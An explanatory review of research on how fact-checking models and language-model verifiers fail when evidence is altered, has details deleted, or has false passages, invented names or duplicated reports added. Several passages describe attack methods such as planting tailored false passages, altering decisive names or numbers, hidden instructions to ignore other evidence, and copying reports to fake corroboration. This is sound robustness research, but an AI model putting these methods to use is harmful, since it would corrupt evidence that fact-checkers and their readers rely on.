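Newer models do better, at least on stories about older events. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, tested models as recent as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on 6,798 synthetic articles. They took claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had assessed and had language models, mainly GPT-5 mini, write articles around them using six strategies. A smaller model then revised the drafts to make them more convincing.

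The strategy nearest to a name swap is "minor misrepresentation", in which a model is prompted to make subtle changes that leave the article inaccurate but coherent. "Fact mismatch" attaches a true claim to the background of a different story. "Contextual fabrication" surrounds a claim with invented organisations, places and events. "False statement expansion" builds the whole article on a false claim. The detectors received the headline and text without evidence, and had to answer 1 for fake or 0 for real. The table gives the share of articles they called fake in the half of the collection where the smaller model revised a single draft up to three times.

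| Model | False statement expansion | Minor misrepresentation | Fact mismatch | Contextual fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 29.2% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 24.1% | 2.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.1 (2025), no reasoning | 86.7% | 48.5% | 50.1% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.1 (2025), medium reasoning | 87.6% | 51.7% | 47.3% | 56.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025), medium reasoning | 94.7% | 66.0% | 65.8% | 78.1% |

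GPT-4o failed to flag more than 98% of the subtly altered articles, and Gemini 3 Flash missed about a third. Reasoning before answering helped GPT-5.1 very little on these articles.

These results don't establish that the models learned to notice small errors, because all 6,798 articles are fake and a program that always answered "fake" would score 100% in every column. GPT-4o may have been strongly biased toward answering "real", and the newer models may just be more likely to answer "fake". These tendencies can't fully explain the results, since Gemini 3 Flash flagged wholly false articles much more often than subtly altered ones. However, the figures don't show how many accurate articles it would also have flagged.

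Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 on true articles, again giving them only the text. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of wrongly calling stories fake was 10.1 percentage points higher for entertainment than for hard news, and GPT-5.2's was 8.8 points higher. The other two showed no comparable difference. In a sample of the errors, Lai found models treating claims about people's private lives as inherently unverifiable. A model that does this might reject the port article whether it credits Ana Costa or the invented Lena Hartwick. In a test made up only of fakes, rejecting the Hartwick version would count as a success.

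One of the benchmark's revisions added made-up organisations, agencies and experts to lend the article authority. Gemini 3 Flash caught these articles more easily than articles revised to add true statements or a more journalistic style. Wang and colleagues suggest that fabricated authorities give a detector more claims to check. Since the detectors could not look anything up, a simpler possibility is that they treat an unfamiliar national institute as suspicious because they would probably recognise a real one. Unfamiliarity would not expose an invented small-town mayor in the same way, because most real ones are just as unfamiliar. GPT-5.1 did comparatively poorly on local and community news.

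*Decoupling Consistency and Conflict across MLLM Layers for Fake News Detection* (October 2026) reports a test with proper controls. The comparison is loose because the detectors process images as well as text, and the edits change objects, scenes, events and claims rather than names in particular. Of the 400 news descriptions that the edits made false, a detector with standard fine-tuning called 74 fake (18.5%). The paper's new method raised this to 169 (42.25%), still less than half. Both detectors accepted every unedited description and every harmless rewording, and both called at least 96 of 100 original news items real, so a general tendency to call items fake can't explain the detections.

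None of these studies tests a language model on both a true article and a copy with one name changed, as Flores and Hao did with BERT. They also don't cover the strongest models of December 2026. Those models may have learned many more of the relevant facts, but they would still have to rely on the text for news too recent to be in their training data, such as the name of a mayor elected last week.

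## Do verifiers notice when the decisive detail in their evidence changes?

To check a claim about who is mayor, a verifier only has to compare the claim with evidence that names the mayor. Yet in a 2021 test, a verifier trained on FEVER kept its verdict on 44% of claims after the decisive fact in the evidence had changed. Training on altered evidence cut that to 14%. A small language model from 2025 labelled both versions correctly in 84% of pairs without such training, but that test changed only numbers.

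In most of these tests, the experimenters give the verifier its evidence directly, so any mistake is one of judgement, not search. This simplification is fair when the evidence is easy to find. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a single search retrieved the complete reference evidence for 226 of 228 claims.

### How VitaminC builds its pairs

Wikipedia's editors constantly change facts, and each such change leaves behind two nearly identical sentences that disagree. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, used these edits to build VitaminC, a dataset of contrastive pairs:

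1. They gathered about 200 million revisions, mostly of popular articles and the pages those articles link to.
2. A BERT classifier picked out about 305,000 edited sentences that seemed to involve a change of fact. Annotators confirmed 107,056 of them and rejected the rest, such as an edit that only replaced "stringent" with "drastic" and "seriousness" with "severity".
3. For each factual edit, writers composed two claims where they could. The old sentence supports the first claim and refutes the second, and the new sentence does the reverse. If a sentence merely failed to support a claim, the label was "not enough information".

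This produced 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. Schuster and colleagues added another 163,180 by having people rewrite evidence from FEVER so that it supported a claim it had refuted, or vice versa, bringing the total to 488,904.

One pair from the test set turns on a name. The evidence is shortened here.

| Evidence | Claim | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon Network is a television channel owned by Turner Broadcasting System. | Cartoon Network is owned by Turner Broadcasting System. | Supported |
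| Cartoon Network is a television channel owned by Warner Bros. Entertainment. | Cartoon Network is owned by Turner Broadcasting System. | Refuted |

The claim is the same in both rows, so a verifier that judges the claim alone can't get both right. Matching words between claim and evidence often fails too, because the writers avoided copying exact figures where possible. For example, when an edit raised the sales figure for Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 to 5.264 million, one writer used "more than 5 million" in the claim.

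### How FEVER-trained verifiers did

These experiments used two sizes of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, as the verifier: base and a larger one. The last column of the table gives the label-flip rate on FEVER claims with contrastive evidence, and the other columns give accuracy.

| Model and training data | FEVER | VitaminC, hand-made edits | VitaminC, real edits | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
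| Base, FEVER | 95.1% | 79.2% | 54.8% | 55.5% |
| Base, FEVER and VitaminC | 94.2% | 91.1% | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| Larger, FEVER | 96.5% | 84.2% | 58.6% | 64.6% |
| Larger, VitaminC | 76.0% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 89.6% |
| Larger, FEVER and VitaminC | 96.1% | 94.0% | 88.9% | 90.9% |

The base model trained on FEVER scored 95% on FEVER's own test but changed its verdict on only 56% of the contrastive cases, so its pair accuracy can be no higher than 56%. It still changed its verdict far more often than Flores and Hao's article classifiers, which flipped at most 20% of their verdicts when a politician's name changed, though the two tests used different texts and edits.

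Adding VitaminC to the training data raised the flip rate by 26 to 30 points and lowered the FEVER score by less than one point. To check that the contrast mattered, not just the extra data, Schuster and colleagues also trained models on 100,000 examples, varying the share that came from VitaminC. Models trained on a larger share did better on test sets that people had written to expose weaknesses in verifiers.

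The paper's main reported gains are 10 points on adversarial fact verification and 6 on adversarial inference. The first was measured on claims that competitors wrote to break FEVER-trained systems, where the larger ALBERT model scored 72.6% after training on FEVER and 82.5% after training on VitaminC alone. The VitaminC-trained model scored only 76% on FEVER itself, even though part of VitaminC is adapted from FEVER. Training on both datasets brought most of the gain (80.9%) without the loss of accuracy on FEVER. The inference result is less impressive than it sounds, since accuracy rose from about 36% to 43% on a three-label test, where guessing would give about 33%.

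### Names and numbers in VitaminC

Schuster and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for names and numbers, but they manually categorized a sample of the claims. Among claims based on real edits, 48% concerned quantities and 23% entities. Among claims based on hand-made edits, 9% concerned quantities and 58% entities. The FEVER-trained models did much better on the hand-made edits (the base model scored 79%, against 55% on real edits), which hints that changed entities are easier to catch than changed numbers.

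This is only a hint, because the hand-made edits start from FEVER claims, which were familiar material for these models, and that part of the test has no "not enough information" cases. "Entity" is also a broad category here. The paper's example is "Mary of Teck was queen-consort", and an editor could falsify the evidence for that claim by changing only her title. The share of true name swaps must therefore be smaller than 58%, but nobody has counted it.

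Schuster and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, on the Cartoon Network pair, with six worked examples in the prompt. GPT-3 answered "true" when the evidence named Turner and "neither" when it named Warner Bros. The researchers consider the second answer acceptable because the two companies were related, so they changed the owner to the Walt Disney Company, and then wrote that Disney was the channel's only owner. GPT-3 still answered "neither", although the correct verdict was "refuted". ALBERT models trained on VitaminC got all of these right.

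GPT-3 stopped supporting the claim when the name changed, so it responded to the swap, but it failed to recognize the contradiction. Schuster and colleagues had a limited quota of queries and tried only a handful of claims, so their test can't show how often GPT-3 would have failed.

### A newer model and 5,227 changed numbers

In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) used part of VitaminC to test a language model of the kind that now powers many fact-checkers. They selected 5,227 contrastive pairs whose correct labels differ only because a number in the evidence changed. They tested four versions of Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. The first had no extra training. The second was trained further on claims with altered numbers, the third on VitaminC's altered evidence, and the fourth on both.

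| Extra training | Both sides correct | Refuting evidence wrongly read as support | Supporting evidence wrongly read as refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| Altered claims | 54.5% | 31.5% | 15.0% |
| Altered evidence (VitaminC) | 96.6% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Both | 97.2% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The untrained version's score of 84.3% probably understates its ability. The scoring software couldn't read the format of about 6% of its individual answers, and Aarnes and Setty counted those as errors. VitaminC has been public since 2021, though, so some of these sentences may have been in the model's pretraining data, which could have inflated the score.

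The version in the second row was 97.5% accurate on the altered claims it had trained for but, surprisingly, did far worse on altered evidence than the model with no extra training. Aarnes and Setty found that it tended to accept numbers close to the one in the claim, such as a gross of $24.9 million as support for the claim that a film "grossed more than $25 million". It had apparently learned to check whether two figures are close, which worked on its training data because the false claims there contained numbers far from those in the evidence. A prompt describing this mistake raised its pair accuracy to 69%, still below the model's accuracy before the extra training. It had also stopped reasoning before it answered, while the model without extra training wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning per case, which may explain part of the gap.

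Aarnes and Setty tested two commercial models, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, only on altered claims. Both averaged 74% on edits meant to make a true claim false. They were right 90% and 92% of the time when a random number replaced the correct one, but only 17% and 20% of the time when "#" signs replaced the digits. The test counts only "false" as correct for these blanked-out claims, although a claim with its number missing isn't obviously false. The low average is therefore poor evidence that these models overlook changed numbers.

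None of these results cover changed names. A swapped name may be easier to notice than a changed number, since "Costa" and "Hartwick" are plainly different and there is no threshold to work out, but it may be harder when one person goes by several names. If learning to catch altered numbers in claims made a model worse at catching them in evidence, then success with numbers is a weak reason to expect the model to catch changed names.

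### When the detail is missing

An attacker can also delete the decisive name instead of replacing it. If the port article says only that "the mayor" reopened the port, it no longer shows whether Ana Costa did, and the verdict should become "not enough information". Liu and colleagues include deletion in their survey of attacks on evidence.

The main test of whether verifiers notice such changes is *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, by Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022). They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on FEVER, VitaminC and HoVer, a dataset whose claims need evidence from several Wikipedia articles. They then used software to delete either whole sentences from the evidence or grammatically optional parts of a sentence, such as adverbs, dates and subordinate clauses. They used only claims that all three models had judged correctly before the deletion, and asked human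 annotators whether the remaining text was still enough to judge the claim.

Atanasova and colleagues collected 1,000 cases in which all three models kept their original verdict, and annotators found that the evidence had become insufficient in 430 of them. This is not an overall failure rate, because the researchers deliberately collected equal numbers of cases where the models agreed that the evidence was sufficient, agreed that it was insufficient, and disagreed. When all three models answered "not enough information", the annotators agreed in 972 of 1,000 cases, so that answer was much more reliable than an unchanged verdict.

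The models detected missing information least often when an adverb was deleted (21% of cases), followed by subordinate clauses. They detected it most often when a date was deleted (63%), followed by numbers. Among the cases where all three models kept their verdict, the evidence was in fact insufficient in 69% of those missing a whole sentence, but in only 26% of those missing a phrase. Many of the deleted sentences supplied one step in a multi-step inference, like the sentence that places the Rodney King riots in Los Angeles County. Without that step, the models seem to have treated the remaining sentence as sufficient.

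Atanasova and colleagues did not include names among their deletion types. They considered replacing names with pronouns but decided against it, because the new word itself might affect a model's prediction. One of their examples is close to a name deletion, however. The claim is that Atlantic Records originally released Celine Dion's album *Unison*, and the remaining evidence gives only the release date, not the record company. BERT nevertheless classified the claim as supported.

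### Training models to see the gap

Atanasova and colleagues also tried to fix the problem without new human labels. To train a model, they deleted parts of the evidence and kept the versions that the other two models both judged insufficient. They labeled these versions "not enough information" (or "not supported" in HoVer, which has only two labels). They also took a distractor sentence from the same article that shared many words with the claim. They kept the original label when they added this sentence to the full evidence, and they used the sentence alone as another example of insufficient evidence.

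They used these examples for data augmentation, which mixes them into the training set, and for contrastive training, which adds a second term to the loss that training minimises, giving L = L_S + L_CL. L_S penalises wrong verdicts. L_CL pulls the model's internal representation of the original evidence towards that of the version with the distractor added, and pushes it away from those of the insufficient versions.

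Augmentation produced the largest improvement, raising BERT's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) on HoVer from 58.15 to 74.98. Contrastive training raised it almost as much, to 74.91. On FEVER, augmentation raised BERT's score from 59.5 to 67.2, but the model still missed many gaps. Augmentation did better than contrastive training in nearly every comparison. Neither method noticeably reduced accuracy on the ordinary test sets, where the largest gain was 2.6 points.

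The test somewhat favours the remedy, because the same software made the deletions for training and for testing. A separate check used passages that shared words with the claim but belonged to a different claim. BERT trained on FEVER correctly answered "not enough information" for 82% of these, and for 90% after augmentation. The augmented training therefore helped with more than deletions, but a wholly irrelevant passage is easier to recognise than a relevant one with text deleted.

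Newer models still sometimes give definite verdicts when the evidence is irrelevant. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model given evidence meant for other claims reached a definite verdict on 43 of 300 claims, and a 27-billion-parameter model did so on 21. Most of these verdicts matched the reference label, which suggests that the models were relying on the claim's wording or on memory.

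### Wrong names in texts checked against a document

Companies increasingly use verifiers to check whether a chatbot's answer or summary agrees with its source document. Small details are a weak point for these verifiers. Of the verifier errors that *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) classified, 47.1% involved missing a fine-grained detail of the statement, and 7.3% were numerical. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often verifiers go wrong.

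In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) give a breakdown by type of error. They had language models summarise news and encyclopedia articles, then insert one error into each summary. An entity error usually swaps a name for another from the same document. For example, a summary of the port article might credit the harbourmaster with reopening the port. The category also includes technical terms shortened until they mean something else, such as "net revenue" where the source means only one part of it.

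The models had to name the type of error or declare the summary free of errors. Each cell below gives the share of errors whose exact type the model named, followed by the share it passed as error-free, which is the more serious failure. In most of the remaining cases, the model caught the error but put it in the wrong category. InFi-Checker is an 8-billion-parameter model that Bai and colleagues trained for this task.

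| Type of error | Cases | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 | o3 | InFi-Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | 21 | 62% / 14% | 71% / 14% | 57% / 24% | 90% / 5% |
| Wrong action or relation | 85 | 85% / 4% | 75% / 6% | 81% / 1% | 95% / 1% |
| Wrong time, place or other circumstance | 29 | 45% / 0% | 55% / 3% | 59% / 3% | 79% / 0% |
| Wrong pronoun or merged sentences | 64 | 75% / 6% | 16% / 17% | 56% / 2% | 95% / 0% |
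| Reversed cause or order of events | 30 | 0% / 60% | 13% / 50% | 3% / 37% | 87% / 3% |
| Added detail absent from the document | 38 | 95% / 0% | 89% / 0% | 82% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

The three general-purpose models missed more wrong entities than wrong actions, though far fewer than reversed causes. There were only 21 entity errors, of which the models missed three, three and five, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's 62% runs from 41% to 79%. These models also correctly cleared 87% to 94% of the accurate summaries, so they weren't catching errors simply by flagging everything. GPT-5's result is less convincing because it named 62% of the entity errors but declared only 41% of the accurate summaries free of errors.

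The last row matters for fictitious entities because the added details included invented names that appear nowhere in the document. No model in the table judged any summary containing one to be error-free. Models more often missed a wrong name that does occur in the document. If the same holds for a name swap, crediting the port's reopening to the harbourmaster would be a more effective attack than crediting it to Lena Hartwick.

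All these errors are in the text being checked, and the source document is accurate. Aarnes and Setty's results with numbers suggest that a model that catches errors in the checked text may still miss them in the evidence. InFi-Checker's 90% on entity errors did not hold up even for errors in the checked text. In a second test by Bai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 inserted all the errors, whereas GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had inserted those in the training data. InFi-Checker then named only 38% of the entity errors correctly, and o3 only 19%.

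## What happens when a false sentence is added to accurate evidence?

An attacker who can't remove a true sentence from a source can still add a false one. Suppose the port article contains "Mayor Ana Costa reopened the port" and an attacker adds "Mayor Lena Hartwick reopened the port." The evidence still supports the claim "Ana Costa reopened the port", because two people can reopen a port together, so a verifier that changes its verdict from "supported" is oversensitive. The original article didn't support the claim "Lena Hartwick reopened the port", but the added sentence directly supports it.

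Verifiers from 2020 and 2021 handled the first situation fairly well and the second badly. They also changed many verdicts when given additional sentences irrelevant to the claim. Newer language models are vulnerable too. In one 2025 test, adding a single false passage to the evidence reversed GPT-4o's verdict on 44% of FEVER claims.

### Jeff Dean and the Champ Bowl

The basic experiment comes from a related task, answering questions about a Wikipedia paragraph. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) appended to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but had different names, numbers or adjectives, and so didn't answer it. One question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph contained the answer, John Elway. When they added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl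 XXXIV," BiDAF, one of the stronger models of the time, changed its answer from Elway to Dean.

The added sentence lowered the average F1 score across 16 models from 75.4 to 36.4. That is close to a worst case, because Jia and Liang had up to five candidate sentences per question and kept the one that hurt the model most. When they picked a sentence at random, the models' average fell to about 47. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with the randomly picked sentences.

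Jia and Liang found that in 96.6% of their four main models' failures, the wrong answer came from the added sentence. They also examined 100 of BiDAF's failures, and in 75 of them the added sentence contained a changed name, so a wrong name often didn't stop the sentence from misleading the model. This doesn't prove that names are the most effective thing to change, because Jia and Liang didn't count the changed names in sentences that BiDAF resisted.

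Jia and Liang call this fault "overstability". The model treats "Champ Bowl XXXIV" as if it were "Super Bowl XXXIII", so it is too stable when names change. It is also oversensitive, because this confusion changes its answer when the correct answer hasn't changed. The same error that leaves the verdict unchanged when an attacker replaces the decisive name can change the verdict when an attacker adds a sentence.

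Training BiDAF on similarly altered paragraphs raised its score on the altered test paragraphs from 34.8 to 70.4. When Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject a few particular names.

That result is a reason to be cautious about *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026). In it, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh nearly closed the gap for ELECTRA-base, a small 2020 model, but they trained and tested it on the same kind of distractor. Larger models resist distractors better, though not completely. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4 lost 7 F1 points when each question came with two fake paragraphs and 14 when it came with four.

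### The Stefan Blur sentence

Du and colleagues applied the idea to fact-checking. They tested CorefBERT (2020), KGAT (2020) and MLA (2021), which ranked high on FEVER at the time. For each claim, they appended new sentences to relevant Wikipedia articles without changing the existing text.

They wrote the new sentences in two ways. The first method replaced names and numbers in the claim or swapped words for their opposites. It turned the claim about Damon Albarn's 2011 debut album into the sentence about Stefan Blur and 1822. The second used a paraphrasing program that kept the claim's meaning, as in "His debut album was released in 2011." For comparison, they also added the claim itself to the evidence. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the original label.

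| Evidence | CorefBERT | KGAT | MLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.05% | 70.76% | 75.92% |
| With replaced names and numbers added | 53.83% | 42.82% | 60.93% |
| With a paraphrase of the claim added | 32.62% | 37.22% | 52.72% |
| With the claim itself added | 4.78% | 11.90% | 25.17% |

The paraphrases did more damage, but they are a poor test of how accurately a verifier compares a claim with its evidence. The experiment used only claims that Wikipedia either refuted or didn't settle, and a paraphrase asserts the claim. If the original evidence didn't settle the claim, "supported" is the correct verdict on the edited evidence under FEVER's rules. Du and colleagues count that verdict as an error because the claim is no better founded than before. If the original evidence refuted the claim, the edited evidence contradicts itself, and FEVER has no label for that. The last two rows therefore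 mostly measure how far the systems treat their sources as reliable.

The row with replaced names is a better test of reading, because a sentence about Stefan Blur gives no information about Damon Albarn. Accuracy should have stayed the same, but it fell by 15 to 28 points.

| Correct verdict and evidence | CorefBERT | KGAT | MLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted, original evidence | 74.03% | 72.50% | 78.71% |
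| Refuted, replaced names and numbers added | 66.50% | 68.90% | 81.83% |
| Not enough information, original evidence | 72.07% | 69.01% | 73.13% |
| Not enough information, replaced names and numbers added | 41.15% | 16.74% | 40.02% |

Most of the loss is on claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. KGAT did worse on these than random guessing among the three labels. MLA lost 33 points on them but gained three on refuted claims, a difference that isn't visible in its overall score of 60.93%.

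MLA's gain probably reflects confusion between entities rather than resistance. A sentence about a debut album released in 1822 looks like a denial that a debut album came out in 2011, if the reader ignores whose album it is. A verifier that makes this mistake will answer "refuted" more often, which raises its accuracy on refuted claims and lowers it on claims that the evidence doesn't settle. Chen and colleagues found the same confusion when they paired claims with irrelevant sentences.

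This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Du and colleagues don't report which wrong labels the verdicts moved to in this experiment. Some may have moved to "supported". Some of the new verdicts may even have been correct. If the software altered only the year, for example, the new sentence would date Albarn's own debut album to 1822, which contradicts the claim.

### What happens to true claims

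None of these figures applies to the claim about Ana Costa, because Du and colleagues left supported claims out of their main tests. An attacker needs a believable counterclaim to overturn a true claim, and the researchers' software seldom produced one. For example, it changed "Potter" to "bee" when it had to contradict the claim that Ron Weasley is part of the Harry Potter series.

Du and colleagues also tested supported claims in a side experiment, in which they added whole fabricated documents to the evidence. KGAT's accuracy rose slightly, from 86.2% to 87.5%. They then wrote counterclaims by hand for 100 supported claims, and accuracy rose from 92% to 93%. The language model Grover generated the fabricated documents, which sometimes included details consistent with the truth. Given the counterclaim "Bessie Smith was a vegetarian", it produced a text that also said Smith sang in a choir,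 which fits the original claim that she was a singer.

Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022) had a little more success in *Fact-Saboteurs*. They wrote counterclaims for 150 supported claims, generated matching sentences and added them to the evidence. KGAT's accuracy fell as they added more sentences, but many verdicts did not change. In one name-swap example, the claim is that Fox 2000 Pictures released the film *Soul Food*, and three added sentences credit Columbia Pictures instead. All three were among the five sentences that reached the verifier. KGAT still answered "supported", and its probability for that answer fell only from 0.96 to 0.86.

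Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that the verifier searches for any sentence that agrees with the claim and ignores the ones that disagree. It would then still label a true claim "supported" after a false sentence is added, because the true sentence is still there. This looks like robustness, but the verifier would also label a false claim "supported" as soon as one sentence agreed with it.

Another of their results fits this account. When they removed the genuine evidence for the 150 claims, KGAT classified 42.0% of them as supported. When they replaced that evidence with the generated sentences, which were supposed to contradict the claims, the figure rose to 52.6%. Part of the reason is that counterclaims containing "not" sometimes led to sentences that agreed with the original claim. But the figure would also rise if the verifier overlooked the difference between Fox and Columbia.

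If this is right, a model would probably still label the claim about Costa "supported" after a false sentence about Hartwick is added to the port article, and it would label the claim about Hartwick "supported" too. An attacker could then get a false claim accepted without changing the verdict on the true one.

### The sentence has to be found first

An added sentence matters only if the system retrieves it. Abdelnabi and Fritz distinguish an attacker's two possible goals, which retrieval affects differently. The attacker can hide evidence, by making a true sentence hard to find or removing its useful detail, or plant evidence that agrees with a false claim.

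Hiding evidence worked only when the altered sentence replaced the original. In one version, a paraphrase that left out the relevant detail cut KGAT's accuracy on supported claims from 89.0% to 51.0%, but accuracy was 88.8% when the original sentence stayed in the collection. Planting false evidence worked almost as well when the original sentences remained. Accuracy on refuted claims fell from 71.2% to 49.2% when the false sentences replaced the originals and to 51.2% when they were added to them. In the strongest version, adding a single sentence lowered accuracy to 44%.

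Planted sentences are also easy for the retriever to find. It picked up 70% to 99% of them, depending on the method, compared with 17% to 61% of the sentences meant to hide evidence. A sentence that asserts a claim tends to share words with it, and retrievers rank sentences higher when they resemble the claim. "Mayor Lena Hartwick reopened the port" would rank high for a claim about Hartwick and fairly high for the claim about Costa. A planted sentence still has to be on a page that the system opens.

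Du and colleagues' experiment with added documents shows how much accuracy depends on which sentences are selected as evidence. They had Grover write ten articles for each claim, with the claim as the title, and made them available alongside Wikipedia. KGAT's accuracy fell from 70.76% to 29.02%, and MLA's from 75.92% to 51.86%. When they replaced the Grover articles with 74 million ordinary web documents, KGAT's accuracy fell by less than four points. Its retriever found a web document for 99% of claims but seldom selected sentences from those documents, probably because hardly anyone had written about the exact claim.

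MLA's better result depended heavily on its retriever. When Du and colleagues gave MLA's verifier the sentences that KGAT's retriever had selected, its accuracy on refuted claims dropped from 71.84% to 23.42%, below the 42.45% that KGAT's own verifier scored on the same sentences. The two retrievers differed less than this drop suggests, since fabricated text made up 50.1% of the sentences that MLA's retriever selected and 62.5% of those that KGAT's selected. Du and colleagues think the verifiers had adapted to their own retrievers in training and handled other selections badly.

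The fabricated sentences did harm mostly through their content, rather than by crowding out genuine sentences. When Du and colleagues replaced them with random Wikipedia sentences, KGAT lost only 7 to 8 points. Adding more evidence didn't dilute the effect, since one fabricated sentence among ten did about as much damage as one among five.

These experiments make the attacker's job somewhat too easy. Grover received the exact wording of each claim and copied it about a fifth of the time. Du and colleagues also assumed that the system would find a fabricated document that mentioned the right names. In practice, an attacker has to guess what people will ask and get the page into the search results.

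### Language models with one bad source

A general-purpose language model can compare several passages, so it might notice when one conflicts with the others. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o and other models, giving each the ten best-ranked passages for a claim. The genuine passages stayed in the collection, so the false ones had to rank high enough against them to be included. Wu and colleagues counted only complete reversals of the verdict, from "supported" to "refuted" or vice versa.

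Adding one false passage reversed GPT-4o's verdict on 44% of the FEVER claims, and adding five reversed 63%. On scientific claims, the figures were 48% and 82%. These passages were unusually persuasive because Wu and colleagues had a language model tailor them to the evidence a fact-checker would probably find. Passages fabricated with an older method reversed only 10% of the FEVER verdicts when one was added and 37% when five were added. A single sentence with a wrong name would presumably be less convincing than a tailored passage, but Wu and colleagues did not test one.

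In *GPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used changed names more directly. They gave the model three documents, of which between zero and three were false. One of their four attacks took a real document and altered details that decide the claim, such as names, numbers, dates or causes. On average, this attack did more damage than wholly fabricated text or hidden instructions to ignore the other evidence.

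| Altered documents | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 52.7% |
| One of three | 38.7% | 39.2% |
| Two of three | 33.2% | 30.4% |
| All three | 18.2% | 8.8% |

The scores are low even without false documents because the model had to choose among six labels, including "mostly true" and "half true", and only an exact match counted. With partial credit for neighbouring labels, GPT-5.4's score fell from 77.2 to 69.8 when one document was false, so many of the new errors were small. Each false document also replaced a genuine one, so some of the drop may come from the missing evidence. Splitting the claim into smaller facts first gave no general protection, and GPT-5.4 scored only 16.8% with this method when one document was altered.

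One false source among three is therefore a problem for fairly recent models, though usually not a disastrous one. The damage grows with the number of false documents, which an attacker can easily increase by copying them.

### When one false report becomes three

Language models often give a claim more weight when it is repeated, even if the repetition comes from the same source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models two descriptions of a fictional person, place or organisation that conflicted in one detail. Most models preferred a description from a government body to one from a social media user. When the prompt contained the user's description twice, both times from the same account, every model switched to the user's version. When the prompt instead contained the description once and attributed it to two users, the models kept to the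 government's version.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examines how this affects models that judge news. Copying is common in news. In a sample of 200,000 articles from 2017 to 2019, the study's software linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet, and many copies were probably missing from the sample.

They first gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, each with one or more invented news reports. The table shows the share each model accepted as true.

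| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (2024) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Believing the reports isn't in itself a mistake, because the people were fictitious and the models had nothing else to go on. They accepted true claims about invented people at almost the same rates. Llama 3.2 and phi4 clearly made the mistake of treating copies as confirmation, even with the note. The apparent rises for the two Gemini models between one report and three copies are too small to be statistically reliable.

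Gemini 2.5 Pro perhaps overreacted to the note that the three reports had a common source. It accepted 64% of the claims when given one report, but none when given three reports and the note. It also rejected true claims in that condition. A sensible reader would have given the three copies the same weight as one report.

Forcing the models to choose between true and false doesn't explain the effect of copies. When Metales and colleagues also let phi4 answer "unsure", it still accepted 96% of the false claims with three copies, compared with 33% with one report.

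### Counting copies once

The remedy that Metales and colleagues propose is to remove the copies before the model sees them. Their software groups reports that seem to derive from one another and passes on only the earliest in each group. It finds lightly edited copies by comparing the wording. For copies that a language model has reworded, it compares mainly the names, dates and figures. If E(o) is the set of such items in an earlier report, plus its quotations, and E(r) is the set in a later one, then the later report's novelty is

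N(r | o) = |E(r) \ E(o)| / |E(r)|,

the share of its items that the earlier report lacks. Below 0.4, the software treats the later report as a copy. Suppose a second article about the port mentions Lena Hartwick, the port, the town, Monday and a visiting minister, and only the minister is new. Its novelty is 1/5, or 0.2, so the software would discard it. An independent reporter would usually have found other witnesses and figures.

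Metales and colleagues tested this by inserting true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles. About half of the false claims were about invented people, and the rest misstated known facts. Each entry is the share of claims the model accepted, first with every report and then with one report per group.

| Claims and how they spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, copies removed | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, copies removed |
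|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, near-identical reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, reworded copies | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, reworded copies with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, two outlets working together | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The gain on reprints is partly circular, because Metales and colleagues had used the same software to find the reprinted articles. The results for reworded copies are nearly as good and don't have this problem. The third row shows that an attacker can add made-up names and quotations to raise a copy's novelty and make it look like independent reporting. Fictitious entities therefore help the attacker here even when they have nothing to do with the claim.

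Llama 3.2 also scored ten points lower on true claims. It had classified some of them as true only because they were repeated, and the software removed that repetition too.

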